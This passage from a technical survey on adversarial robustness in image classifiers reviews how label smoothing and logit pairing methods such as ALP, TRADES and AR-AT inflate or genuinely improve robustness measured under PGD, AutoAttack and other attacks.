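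Uneven loss surfaces explain how PGD fails against CLP and, for some images, against logit squeezing. But we can't tell from this unevenness alone whether the penalty or the Gaussian noise used in training caused it.

### How label smoothing changes the gradient

Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger gap between the correct logit and the others. Label smoothing gives that gap a finite target. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the smoothed loss in terms of the margins $M_i = z_y - z_i$:

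$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\ne y} M_i + \log\Big(1+\sum_{i \ne y} e^{-M_i}\Big),$$

where α is the amount of smoothing and $K$ the number of classes. The first term penalises large margins and the second penalises small ones. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed labels. With ten classes and α = 0.5, those are 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each wrong one, so every margin should settle at ln(0.55/0.05), or about 2.4. At α = 0.9, the margin should be about 0.75.

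This matches their measurements, in which the logits of a CIFAR-10 network spanned a range of about 20 without smoothing, 2.5 at α = 0.5 and 0.8 at α = 0.9.

Small, equal margins affect the direction PGD takes. At α = 0.5, cross-entropy weights the gradient of the correct logit by 0.45 and the gradient of each wrong logit by 0.05. The attack is therefore directed mainly at lowering the correct logit, and only slightly at raising any particular wrong logit.

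Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. They argue that smoothed labels always produce weaker gradients during training, so the network learns a loss surface that is smooth only near the training images. Their experiments are more convincing than this argument, because smoothed labels do not always weaken gradients. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is −0.1 with the original label and +0.4 with a label smoothed to 0.5.

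### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues trace the failure to what they call imbalanced gradients. An attack can increase the margin loss by raising the highest wrong logit or by lowering the correct one. If the gradients of these two terms point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction, even if following the smaller one would lead to an adversarial example.

For example, suppose the input is a single number, and moving it to the right lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the highest wrong logit at a rate of 1. The margin loss then rises to the right at a rate of 2, so PGD moves right. If the correct logit later levels off, the attack gets stuck. Moving left lowers the loss at first, but the wrong logit may rise steeply further left and overtake the correct one.

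Label smoothing could cause this imbalance by pushing all the wrong logits towards the same value, which tends to shrink their gradients. The imbalance ratio compares two totals, using only the pixels where the two terms' gradients have opposite signs. One total is the size of the net gradient summed over the pixels where the wrong logit's term has the larger gradient, and the other is the same sum over the pixels where the correct logit's term does. The ratio is the larger total divided by the smaller, so totals of 3 and 1 give a ratio of 3.

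Networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation or bilateral training had a much higher ratio than ordinary or adversarially trained networks. Label smoothing also raised the ratio when added to ordinary or adversarial training, though less with adversarial training.

The ratio does not reliably indicate how much a score is inflated. MART, a variant of adversarial training, had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training but was 11 points more accurate under their attack.

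A more direct test changed only the loss in 20-step PGD. On feature scattering and three related defences, raising the highest wrong logit alone was more effective than the full margin loss. On the adversarially trained network, it was less effective, as expected from an attack that ignores half of the objective. Cross-entropy worked about as well as lowering the correct logit alone, which suggests that the correct-logit term dominated the attack.

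The full margin decomposition attack is weaker evidence for the explanation because it also takes larger steps than the PGD attack it is compared with. Against adversarial interpolation, reversing its two stages so that it used the full margin loss first weakened it by only two points. The order of the stages therefore explains little of its advantage over PGD.

### Why the usual checks missed it

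Ma and colleagues ran five standard tests for masked gradients on feature scattering, and it passed all five. The figures are the attacker's success rates.

| Sign of masked gradients | Result for feature scattering |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats PGD | 22.6% for one step, 31.4% for PGD |
| PGD fails with an unlimited budget | 100% |
| Attacks transferred from an ordinary network beat PGD | 11.1% |
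| The gradient-free attack SPSA beats PGD | 28.2% |
| Random sampling succeeds where PGD fails | 0% after 100,000 samples per image |

If the gradient of the loss points the wrong way, so does SPSA's estimate of it. Switching SPSA to the margin decomposition losses, with its other settings unchanged, raised its success rate from 28.2% to 45.6%. This is some of the best evidence for imbalanced gradients, because SPSA had no access to the model's gradients in either case.

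Restarts helped PGD only a little against feature scattering, which kept 64.1% accuracy on 1,000 images after an attack with 400 steps and 100 restarts. Adding momentum to a shorter attack left accuracy at 70.8%, slightly higher than under plain PGD. The gradients evidently pointed in misleading directions across much of the allowed region. On MNIST, by contrast, restarts removed most of the accuracy that CLP kept under a single long attack.

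Ma and colleagues did not test ALP, CLP or logit squeezing, so imbalanced gradients are only a possible explanation for those methods.

### One-step attacks combined with label smoothing

Naseer and colleagues reproduced feature scattering's inflated score with a much simpler training method. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, adding large random noise to each image, taking one gradient-sign step and clipping the result to the budget. They then varied the label smoothing and tested each model with 20-step PGD.

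With noise of up to six times the budget and no smoothing, accuracy under PGD was 0%. Raising the smoothing to 0.75 increased accuracy to about 75%. Most of this effect disappeared when training used a ten-step attack instead of a one-step attack.

The experiment shows that label smoothing and a weak training attack together make the PGD evaluation misleading. Without smoothing, PGD easily broke the model trained with one attack step, and with a stronger training attack, smoothing distorted the evaluation much less. Feature scattering combines smoothing of 0.5 with one attack step, so the same interaction probably accounts for part of its score. However, the simple recipe differs from feature scattering because its attack uses the correct label and it has no optimal transport.

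Label smoothing can also mislead PGD without any training attack. Fu and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images with smoothing of 0.9 and compared it with an adversarially trained network at 8/255:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Label smoothing only |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 51.2% | 74.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 50.7% | 74.1% |
| Multi-targeted PGD, 18 restarts | 50.3% | 25.0% |
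| APGD-CE | 49.4% | 6.9% |
| PGD with diversified starts, 20 restarts | 49.1% | 0.15% |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 85.2% | 8.2% |

Diversified starts use the first steps of the attack to push the logits in random directions, which spreads the starting points more widely than random noise does.

Fu and colleagues think imbalanced gradients are too simple an explanation for these results. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made little difference, while a better starting point or larger steps broke the model almost completely. They say they did not find the underlying reason.

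APGD-CE broke the smoothed model but left feature scattering at 64% accuracy. Attacks transferred from an ordinary network also had little effect on feature scattering, while changing the attack's loss and target class reduced its accuracy far more. Label smoothing therefore seems to cause different kinds of failure depending on the rest of the training.

### Logit regularisation as a defence

Some researchers saw smaller logits and softer labels as useful defences in themselves. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that several forms of label smoothing improved accuracy on clean images and under attack, without lengthening training. The tests used the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, DeepFool and a Carlini–Wagner attack. Fu and colleagues did not attack Goibert's models, but the near-zero accuracy they measured on other models a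 year later makes such results hard to rely on.

Summers and Dinneen got a similar result with label smoothing alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 34.4% under 20-step PGD but 7.2% under 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, 20 steps reduced accuracy to 0.2%. They still recommended label smoothing against black-box attacks, because their smoothed model kept 66.7% accuracy against examples transferred from an ordinary network. The equivalent figure in the test by Fu and colleagues was 8.2%, so any black-box benefit depends heavily on the details of training.

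In a more careful argument, Shafahi and colleagues observed that adversarial training shrinks the gap between logits but shrinks the gradients even more, which raises the ratio $\epsilon_L$. They then tried to get the same effect with less computation by using label smoothing or logit squeezing.

Neither label smoothing nor logit squeezing worked without Gaussian noise. On MNIST, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 0% with label smoothing of 0.75 alone, about 11% with noise alone and 78% with both. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with noise had 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss, compared with 45.8% for an adversarially trained network. When PGD used the margin loss, the accuracies were 48.8% and 46.9%. Logit squeezing with noise also had higher clean accuracy, at 92.7% compared with 87.3%.

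The advantage disappeared in their own stronger test. For a similar model with more noise, nine restarts lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%, but 1,000 steps on the margin loss lowered it from 49.7% to 40.9%. They acknowledged that this was lower than the accuracy of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, squeezing was still more accurate than the baseline after 200 steps, at 26.0% against 16.5%, but that baseline had trained on attacks of only two steps.

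No other group seems to have re-tested these exact models. The closest test is by Mosbach and colleagues, whose squeezing model also used Gaussian noise and fell to 1.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They allowed the attacker twice the budget and used different settings, so the result casts doubt on the claim but doesn't refute it.

Logit regularisation did better as an addition to adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen separated ALP's two effects by using cross-entropy between the clean and adversarial predictions for the pairing, plus an adjustable penalty on the size of the logits. They combined this with light label smoothing and a form of mixup. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255:

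| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Longer PGD attacks left both gains intact, but SPSA cut ALP's lead over adversarial training from about three points to 0.7 and the combined method's lead from about six points to 2.5. Summers and Dinneen concluded that both methods probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD can't reveal, while still adding some real robustness. The evidence for real robustness is weaker for ALP, since SPSA ran on only 1,000 images and a 0.7-point lead amounts to seven images. The combined method has a larger lead, but it lowers clean accuracy by more than seven points.

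## Choosing a pairing loss that survives stronger attacks

After ALP's measured robustness fell, researchers kept training networks to match their outputs on clean and attacked images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known method of this kind, TRADES, a year after ALP. (Zhang and Wang, who designed feature scattering, are a different team.) AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 only from 56.43% to 53.08%, and several of the most robust published models use the same pairing term or a similar one.

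### How TRADES works

The loss combines cross-entropy on clean images with the largest KL divergence that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $p(x)$ stands for the network's predicted probabilities. Zhang and colleagues write the pairing weight as 1/λ, so their λ is the inverse of the one used here, and many later papers call the weight β. On CIFAR-10, a training step runs as follows:

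1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 moves each image very slightly.
2. PGD takes ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255. Each step tries to increase the KL divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction on the copy.
3. The classification loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image, with its correct label.
4. The pairing loss is the KL divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction on the final copy.
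5. The optimiser updates the weights to reduce the classification loss plus λ times the pairing loss.

The noise, like the random start in feature scattering, is necessary because the gradient is zero when the two predictions are identical.

Like virtual adversarial training and feature scattering, TRADES doesn't use the label in its attack. Its optimiser reduces the same divergence that the attack increases, so a low pairing loss means that the worst change PGD could find barely moved the prediction. Feature scattering's training loss, however, is not the quantity its attack increases.

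In the earlier three-class example, with clean logits of (4, 1, 0) and attacked logits of (1, 3, 0), the total loss at λ = 6 is 0.07 + 6 × 1.82, or about 11. Nearly all of it comes from the pairing term.

### The bound behind the loss

Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES from a theorem about two-class classifiers, where the sign of a single score $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. A model can fail on an image under attack in two ways. It makes a natural error if it misclassifies the clean image, and a boundary error if it classifies the clean image correctly but a decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget. The robust error rate is the sum of the natural and boundary error rates.

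The theorem bounds both with quantities that gradient descent can reduce:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \phi\big(\lambda f(x) f(x')\big).$$

Here $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error and $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve. The function $\phi$ is a smooth or piecewise linear substitute for counting errors, $R_\phi$ is its average on clean images, and $R^*_\phi$ is the lowest possible average. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts the excess of $R_\phi$ over $R^*_\phi$ into an excess in the error rate.

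The last term covers boundary errors. If a boundary lies within the budget, some allowed image $x'$ has a score of zero, so the product $f(x)f(x')$ is also zero. The theorem requires φ(0) to be at least 1, so each boundary error adds at least 1 to the sum being averaged. The average is therefore at least the share of images with boundary errors.

With the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), the conversion $\psi^{-1}$ leaves its input unchanged. If the excess loss on clean images is 0.05 and the worst-case pairing term averages 0.30, the robust error is at most 35 percentage points above the lowest possible natural error. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every data distribution. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007.

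None of this certifies a trained network, because the bound requires the true maximum over $x'$ and PGD may find a smaller value. Zhang and colleagues describe the multiclass version, which puts λ outside the pairing loss, as a heuristic. Still, the theorem gives a reason to compare the attacked output with the clean output, whereas ALP's comparison was based on intuition.

### What the pairing weight trades

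A toy example from the same paper shows why λ matters. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between consecutive segments of width ε. A classifier that follows the segments makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can change all of its answers. If a classifier always gives the same answer, it is wrong half the time, but attacks can't raise its error rate. A very small λ favours the first classifier, and a very large λ favours the second.

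Real images show a milder version of this tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with 20-step PGD:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Going from 1 to 3 raises accuracy under attack by five points and lowers clean accuracy by three. Going from 3 to 5 adds only one more point under attack and lowers clean accuracy by another two. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart.

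### TRADES and ALP line by line

| | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| What the training attack changes | Raises the loss on the correct class, or lowers it on a target class | Raises the KL divergence from the clean prediction |
| Images in the classification loss | Clean and attacked, or clean only | Clean only |
| What the pairing loss compares | Logits | Probabilities |
| Distance | Squared difference | KL divergence |
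| Effect of adding 5 to every attacked logit | Changes the pairing loss | None |
| Usual λ | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 6 |
| Theoretical motivation | None | A bound for two classes |

Some criticisms of ALP apply equally to TRADES. Engstrom and colleagues objected that the ALP objective they analysed left attacked images out of the classification loss. TRADES leaves them out too, yet it held up much better, so that omission can't explain ALP's failure by itself. TRADES also leaves an incentive to shrink logits. Multiplying both sets of logits in the example by 0.1 cuts the KL divergence from 1.82 to 0.02, although the network still misclassifies the attacked copy.

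The two losses treat the clean image differently. In this example, ALP with λ = 0.5 pulls the clean image's correct logit down and pushes the attacked copy's correct logit up with the same slope of 3. TRADES with λ = 6 pulls the clean logit down with a slope of 1.6 and pushes the attacked one up with a slope of 4.9, so it acts about three times as strongly on the attacked copy as on the clean image.

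Zhang and colleagues didn't test an ALP model or change these features one at a time, so their results don't show which difference matters most.

### TRADES under stronger attacks

The PGD results in the original evaluation were a good sign. Accuracy was 56.61% after 20 steps and 56.43% after 1,000, so the attack had almost converged. The paper's Carlini–Wagner attack, however, was very weak. It left accuracy at 81.24%, which overstates the model's robustness by at least 28 points.

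A TRADES entry also came first among roughly 2,000 submissions to the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where outsiders chose the attacks. The contest used Tiny ImageNet and let attackers see only predicted labels. On average, attackers had to change images 11.41% more to fool the TRADES entry than to fool the runner-up.

Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to test the released CIFAR-10 model and two defences that act on features. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, by Mao and colleagues (2019), supplements adversarial training with a loss on the distances between feature vectors. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, by Mustafa and colleagues (2019), trains the network to keep the features of different classes far apart.

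| | TRADES | Metric learning | Restricted hidden space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.92% | 86.21% | 89.16% |
| Originally reported robust accuracy | 56.43% | 50.03% | 32.32% |
| APGD-CE | 55.28% | 49.65% | 8.16% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 53.10% | 47.44% | 1.13% |
| Targeted FAB | 53.45% | 47.91% | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 59.43% | 56.98% | 33.91% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | 47.41% | 0.28% |

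For TRADES and metric learning, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within about two points, and Square Attack is the weakest of the four, as expected without gradient masking. The restricted network's accuracy fell to 8.16% under APGD-CE, which uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, whereas exposing feature scattering's weakness required a new loss. Testing the restricted network with Square Attack alone would have supported the original claim.

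### Why one feature loss held up and the other did not

The metric-learning model's robustness probably comes mostly from adversarial training, which it uses alongside the metric-learning loss. *MixACM* (2021) lists the model beside a plain adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and marks both as needing extra backpropagation during training. The plain network scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. Adding the metric-learning loss raised that score by 3.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

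The restricted network's 0.28% is close to the zero that an undefended network scores. If its adversarial training had been effective, it should have kept some robustness. Its ResNet-110 architecture is unlikely to be the cause, because adversarially trained ResNet-18s keep more than 40%.

Two models aren't enough to settle the question, but other results follow the same pattern. Clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing also shape a network's outputs without attacking it during training, and strong attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to almost zero. A loss on features or logits seems to help a model that already trains against a strong attack, but it seems to be a poor substitute for that attack.

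### What the KL divergence does to each image

TRADES and ALP are more similar than their formulas suggest. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* that the KL divergence has the same gradients as a weighted squared difference of logits plus a cross-entropy with soft labels. The work extends their earlier paper, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024).

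Let the clean image have logits $z$ and probabilities $p$, and its attacked copy logits $z'$ and probabilities $q$. The equivalent loss is

$$\frac14\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k \big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_j p_j \log q_j .$$

In the first sum, training treats the weights $p_j p_k$ and the attacked logits as constants, so this part changes only the clean logits. In the second, it treats the clean probabilities as constants, so this part changes only the attacked logits, using the clean prediction as a soft label. The total differs in value from the KL divergence, but gradient descent changes the network in the same way.

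The squared part compares the gaps between logits, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect. In the example, the gap between the first two classes is 3 on the clean image and −2 on the copy, a difference of 5. The weight on that pair is 0.94 × 0.05, or about 0.04, and the other two pairs have weights of 0.016 and 0.0008. If every pair had the same weight, the squared part would be proportional to ALP's squared distance with the useless constant shift removed.

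These weights almost vanish when the network is confident. If one class has a probability of 0.999, no pair of different classes can have a weight above 0.001, so the squared part barely affects that image. Cui and colleagues therefore made the weights more even by raising them to the power 0.4, which turns 0.04 into about 0.28. They also computed the weights from the average prediction for the image's class, because a wrong prediction on a single hard image would otherwise concentrate the weights on the wrong class. Finally, they let the squared part move the attacked logits as well as the clean ones.

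They added these changes in stages to an improved version of TRADES on CIFAR-100:

| Pairing loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Equivalent two-part loss | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared part also moves attacked logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| More even weights, from each image | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| More even weights, from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

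The first two rows agree closely, as expected from the proof. Most of the gain in robustness comes from evening out the weights, which makes the loss more like ALP's. This is good evidence that squared logit differences do no harm when the rest of the training is sound.

The gains are small when the baseline is already strong. With 20 million generated training images for CIFAR-10, replacing the KL loss raised AutoAttack accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.44% to 92.16%. With 50 million for CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 38.83% to 39.37%, and clean accuracy also rose by about a point. These are averages over three runs.

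### When pairing conflicts with classification

Pairing losses tend to lower clean accuracy. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) investigated why by pairing features instead of logits. Their initial loss combined cross-entropy on both clean and attacked images with a cosine distance between the two sets of features.

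They found that the gradient of the pairing loss conflicted with that of the classification loss for more than 40% of the parameters. To find out why, they split the pairing loss into two halves. One half moves the attacked features towards the clean ones, which should remove the effect of the attack. The other moves the clean features towards the attacked ones, which may damage a good representation. Training on only the second half produced strong conflict, while training on only the first mostly removed it.

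Keeping only the first half requires a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the clean features as a constant. Waseda and colleagues also found a problem with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations using their mean and variance. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so a shared layer uses a mixture that suits neither. They therefore gave clean images a separate set of these layers during training. At test time, the network uses the set for attacked images on every input.

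The table shows both changes on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Changes | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93%, 46.50% | 86.25%, 41.17% |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47%, 45.21% | 86.60%, 42.04% |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35%, 47.96% | 87.13%, 47.31% |
| Both | 85.51%, 49.30% | 88.27%, 47.98% |

Separate normalisation helped in every case, but the stop-gradient helped reliably only when combined with it. Reducing the conflict between gradients is therefore not enough to improve the model. Waseda and colleagues think the stop-gradient weakens the pairing, so the clean and attacked features differ more and shared normalisation works even less well.

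Their complete method, AR-AT, also adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones, and pairs several layers at once. They compared it with LBGAT, which trains one network to match another network's clean logits:

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
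| ResNet-18 | LBGAT | 85.00% | 48.85% |
| ResNet-18 | AR-AT | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial training | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | LBGAT | 88.19% | 52.56% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT | 90.89% | 50.77% |

AR-AT's main benefit is higher clean accuracy. On the larger network it is slightly less robust than TRADES, which is easy to miss because the paper ranks methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy. Averaging AR-AT's weights over the course of training raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 54.03%, but the other methods in the table didn't use weight averaging.

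High similarity between clean and attacked features is also a poor sign of robustness. The starting version, with neither change, had a cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest of any method measured. AR-AT had a similarity of 0.9450 but higher clean and robust accuracy. A network can make its features similar by discarding information it needs to tell classes apart.

The squared part of the KL divergence pulls the clean logits towards the attacked ones. Cui et al. strengthen this pull while Waseda et al. remove it, so their advice appears to conflict. But every row of Cui et al.'s ablation keeps the pull, so they never tested removing it.

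Waseda and colleagues tested the stop-gradient on a version of TRADES with separate normalisation and an added classification loss on attacked images. It raised clean accuracy from 82.13% to 85.62% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.97% to 48.58%. On this evidence, the pull on the clean image lowers clean accuracy and has little effect on robustness.

### Training runs in which TRADES misleads PGD

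A good result for the released TRADES model doesn't guarantee the next one. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs came out like this:

| | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
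| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A builder who compared the runs by clean accuracy and PGD would have kept the worse model. Square Attack gave it away at once.

Li and colleagues then counted how often this happened. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

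| λ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at λ = 3, even with the smallest batch, but not at λ = 1. The number of classes also seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of 18 runs was unstable, and it used λ = 1. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, five of the six runs with λ = 1 or 3 were unstable.

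To diagnose the failure, they measured how far PGD was from converging. The measure, known as FOSC (first-order stationary condition), is

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - (x^k - x)\cdot\nabla_x L(x^k),$$

where $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. In the three-pixel example from the first section, it is about 0.17 after one step, when each pixel has moved 0.06 of the allowed 0.1. After the second step, every pixel has reached its limit and the measure is zero.

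In the unstable run, FOSC jumped at epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The loss surface became jagged, and the attack's gradients pointed in different directions from one step to the next. In some epochs the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, much as in label leaking. The gradient of the KL term also spiked, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the training attack and was masking gradients.

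Some runs recovered by themselves after one unusually large update, so Li and colleagues try to force one when needed. They compute FOSC after every epoch, and if it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is too high. With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, a popular technique for smoothing the loss, didn't help.

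Li and colleagues say that plain TRADES should not be fully trusted as a baseline on tasks with many classes. That caution is reasonable for new training runs, but it doesn't discredit the original CIFAR-10 result, which used λ = 6. Naseer and colleagues found that PGD, AutoAttack and their own attack performed about equally well against TRADES, as expected when a model doesn't mask gradients. Adding label smoothing of 0.5 didn't cause masking either, but it lowered robust accuracy from 52.8% to 51.9%.

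### The current leaders

RobustBench ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. The table gives selected entries for a budget of 8/255, except TRADES, which uses 0.031.

| Dataset and place | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Pairing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | 93.68% | 73.71% | Probably TRADES |
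| CIFAR-10, 5th | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 93.25% | 70.69% | KL divergence |
| CIFAR-10, 9th | *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | 92.16% | 67.73% | Modified KL |
| CIFAR-10, 67th | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | KL divergence |
| CIFAR-100, 1st | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 75.22% | 42.66% | KL divergence |
| CIFAR-100, 4th | *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | 73.85% | 39.18% | Modified KL |

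The leaderboard doesn't list training losses, so the last column relies on other evidence. Cui and colleagues built on the *Better Diffusion Models* code and say they replaced only its KL loss, so the CIFAR-100 leader evidently trains with a pairing term. The paper behind the CIFAR-10 leader calculates its training compute for TRADES with ten attack steps, which strongly suggests that the model was trained with TRADES. The second-placed model on each list adds an operation to the leader's trained network.

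Most of the progress since 2019 probably comes from larger networks and more training data. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, *Better Diffusion Models* has two entries trained with 50 million generated images, a smaller network that scores 38.77% and a larger one that scores 42.66%. This gap of almost four points is about seven times what Cui and colleagues gained on the smaller network by changing the pairing loss. Their models rank highest for their size on both lists, but they are not the most robust overall.

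The newest entries on both lists date from 2024, so stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted. AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of top-ranked models. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its extra operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

### Choices for a builder

The choice of what to match seems to matter less than the early failures of ALP suggested. TRADES matches probabilities, LBGAT matches logits by their squared difference, and AR-AT matches features, yet their AutoAttack accuracies on a ResNet-18 are within half a percentage point of each other. Probabilities are the simplest option because they require no choice of layer. For matching features, later layers are the better choice. When Waseda and colleagues tried four sets of late layers in a ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step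 PGD stayed between 51.8% and 52.3%.

Holding the clean side fixed is worth trying when clean accuracy matters. A stop-gradient does this within a single network with almost no extra computation, while LBGAT uses a second network and needs more memory. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a variant of TRADES that matches attacked copies of extra, unlabelled images to the predictions of a fixed, ordinarily trained model. With a stop-gradient, clean images should also have their own normalisation layers during training, but the network should use the layers for attacked images at test time. When Waseda and colleagues used the clean-image layers at test time instead, clean accuracy rose to 92.84%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

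The training attack has to search for damaging changes. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with the method of Zheng and colleagues, which pairs each image with a randomly noisy copy, and the model kept only 0.15% accuracy under 20-step PGD. TRADES and AR-AT both train with ten PGD steps. The attack can maximise a loss other than the pairing loss. AR-AT's attack raises cross-entropy, but AR-AT also trains on the cross-entropy of the attacked images. Ten steps are a sensible starting point but no guarantee, as the unstable TRADES runs show, so it makes sense to track FOSC during training.

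The pairing weight λ doesn't carry over from one loss to another. TRADES typically uses 1 to 6, while AR-AT's cosine distance works best at about 30 on a ResNet-18 and 100 on a WideResNet-34-10. Each new loss or architecture therefore needs its own search, with several random seeds and an attack stronger than PGD. Li and colleagues' results for TRADES on CIFAR-100, with a learning rate that falls during training, show what can happen otherwise:

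| λ | Clean accuracy | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

Accuracy under PGD is almost the same in all three rows, so someone tuning λ with PGD would choose λ = 1 for its higher clean accuracy and get a model that AutoAttack almost completely breaks.

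## Matching clean and attacked representations in vision-language and language models

ALP and TRADES compare a classifier's outputs over a fixed list of classes. Many current models have no such list. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector that other systems use for many purposes, and a language model writes text. Researchers have adapted the idea by training these models to give an attacked input the same vector, activations or answer as the clean one. In most of this work, a frozen copy of the original model processes the clean input.

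### Robust CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and captions to vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. To classify a picture, CLIP embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" for each candidate class and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about images, pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, so an attack on the encoder can affect them too.

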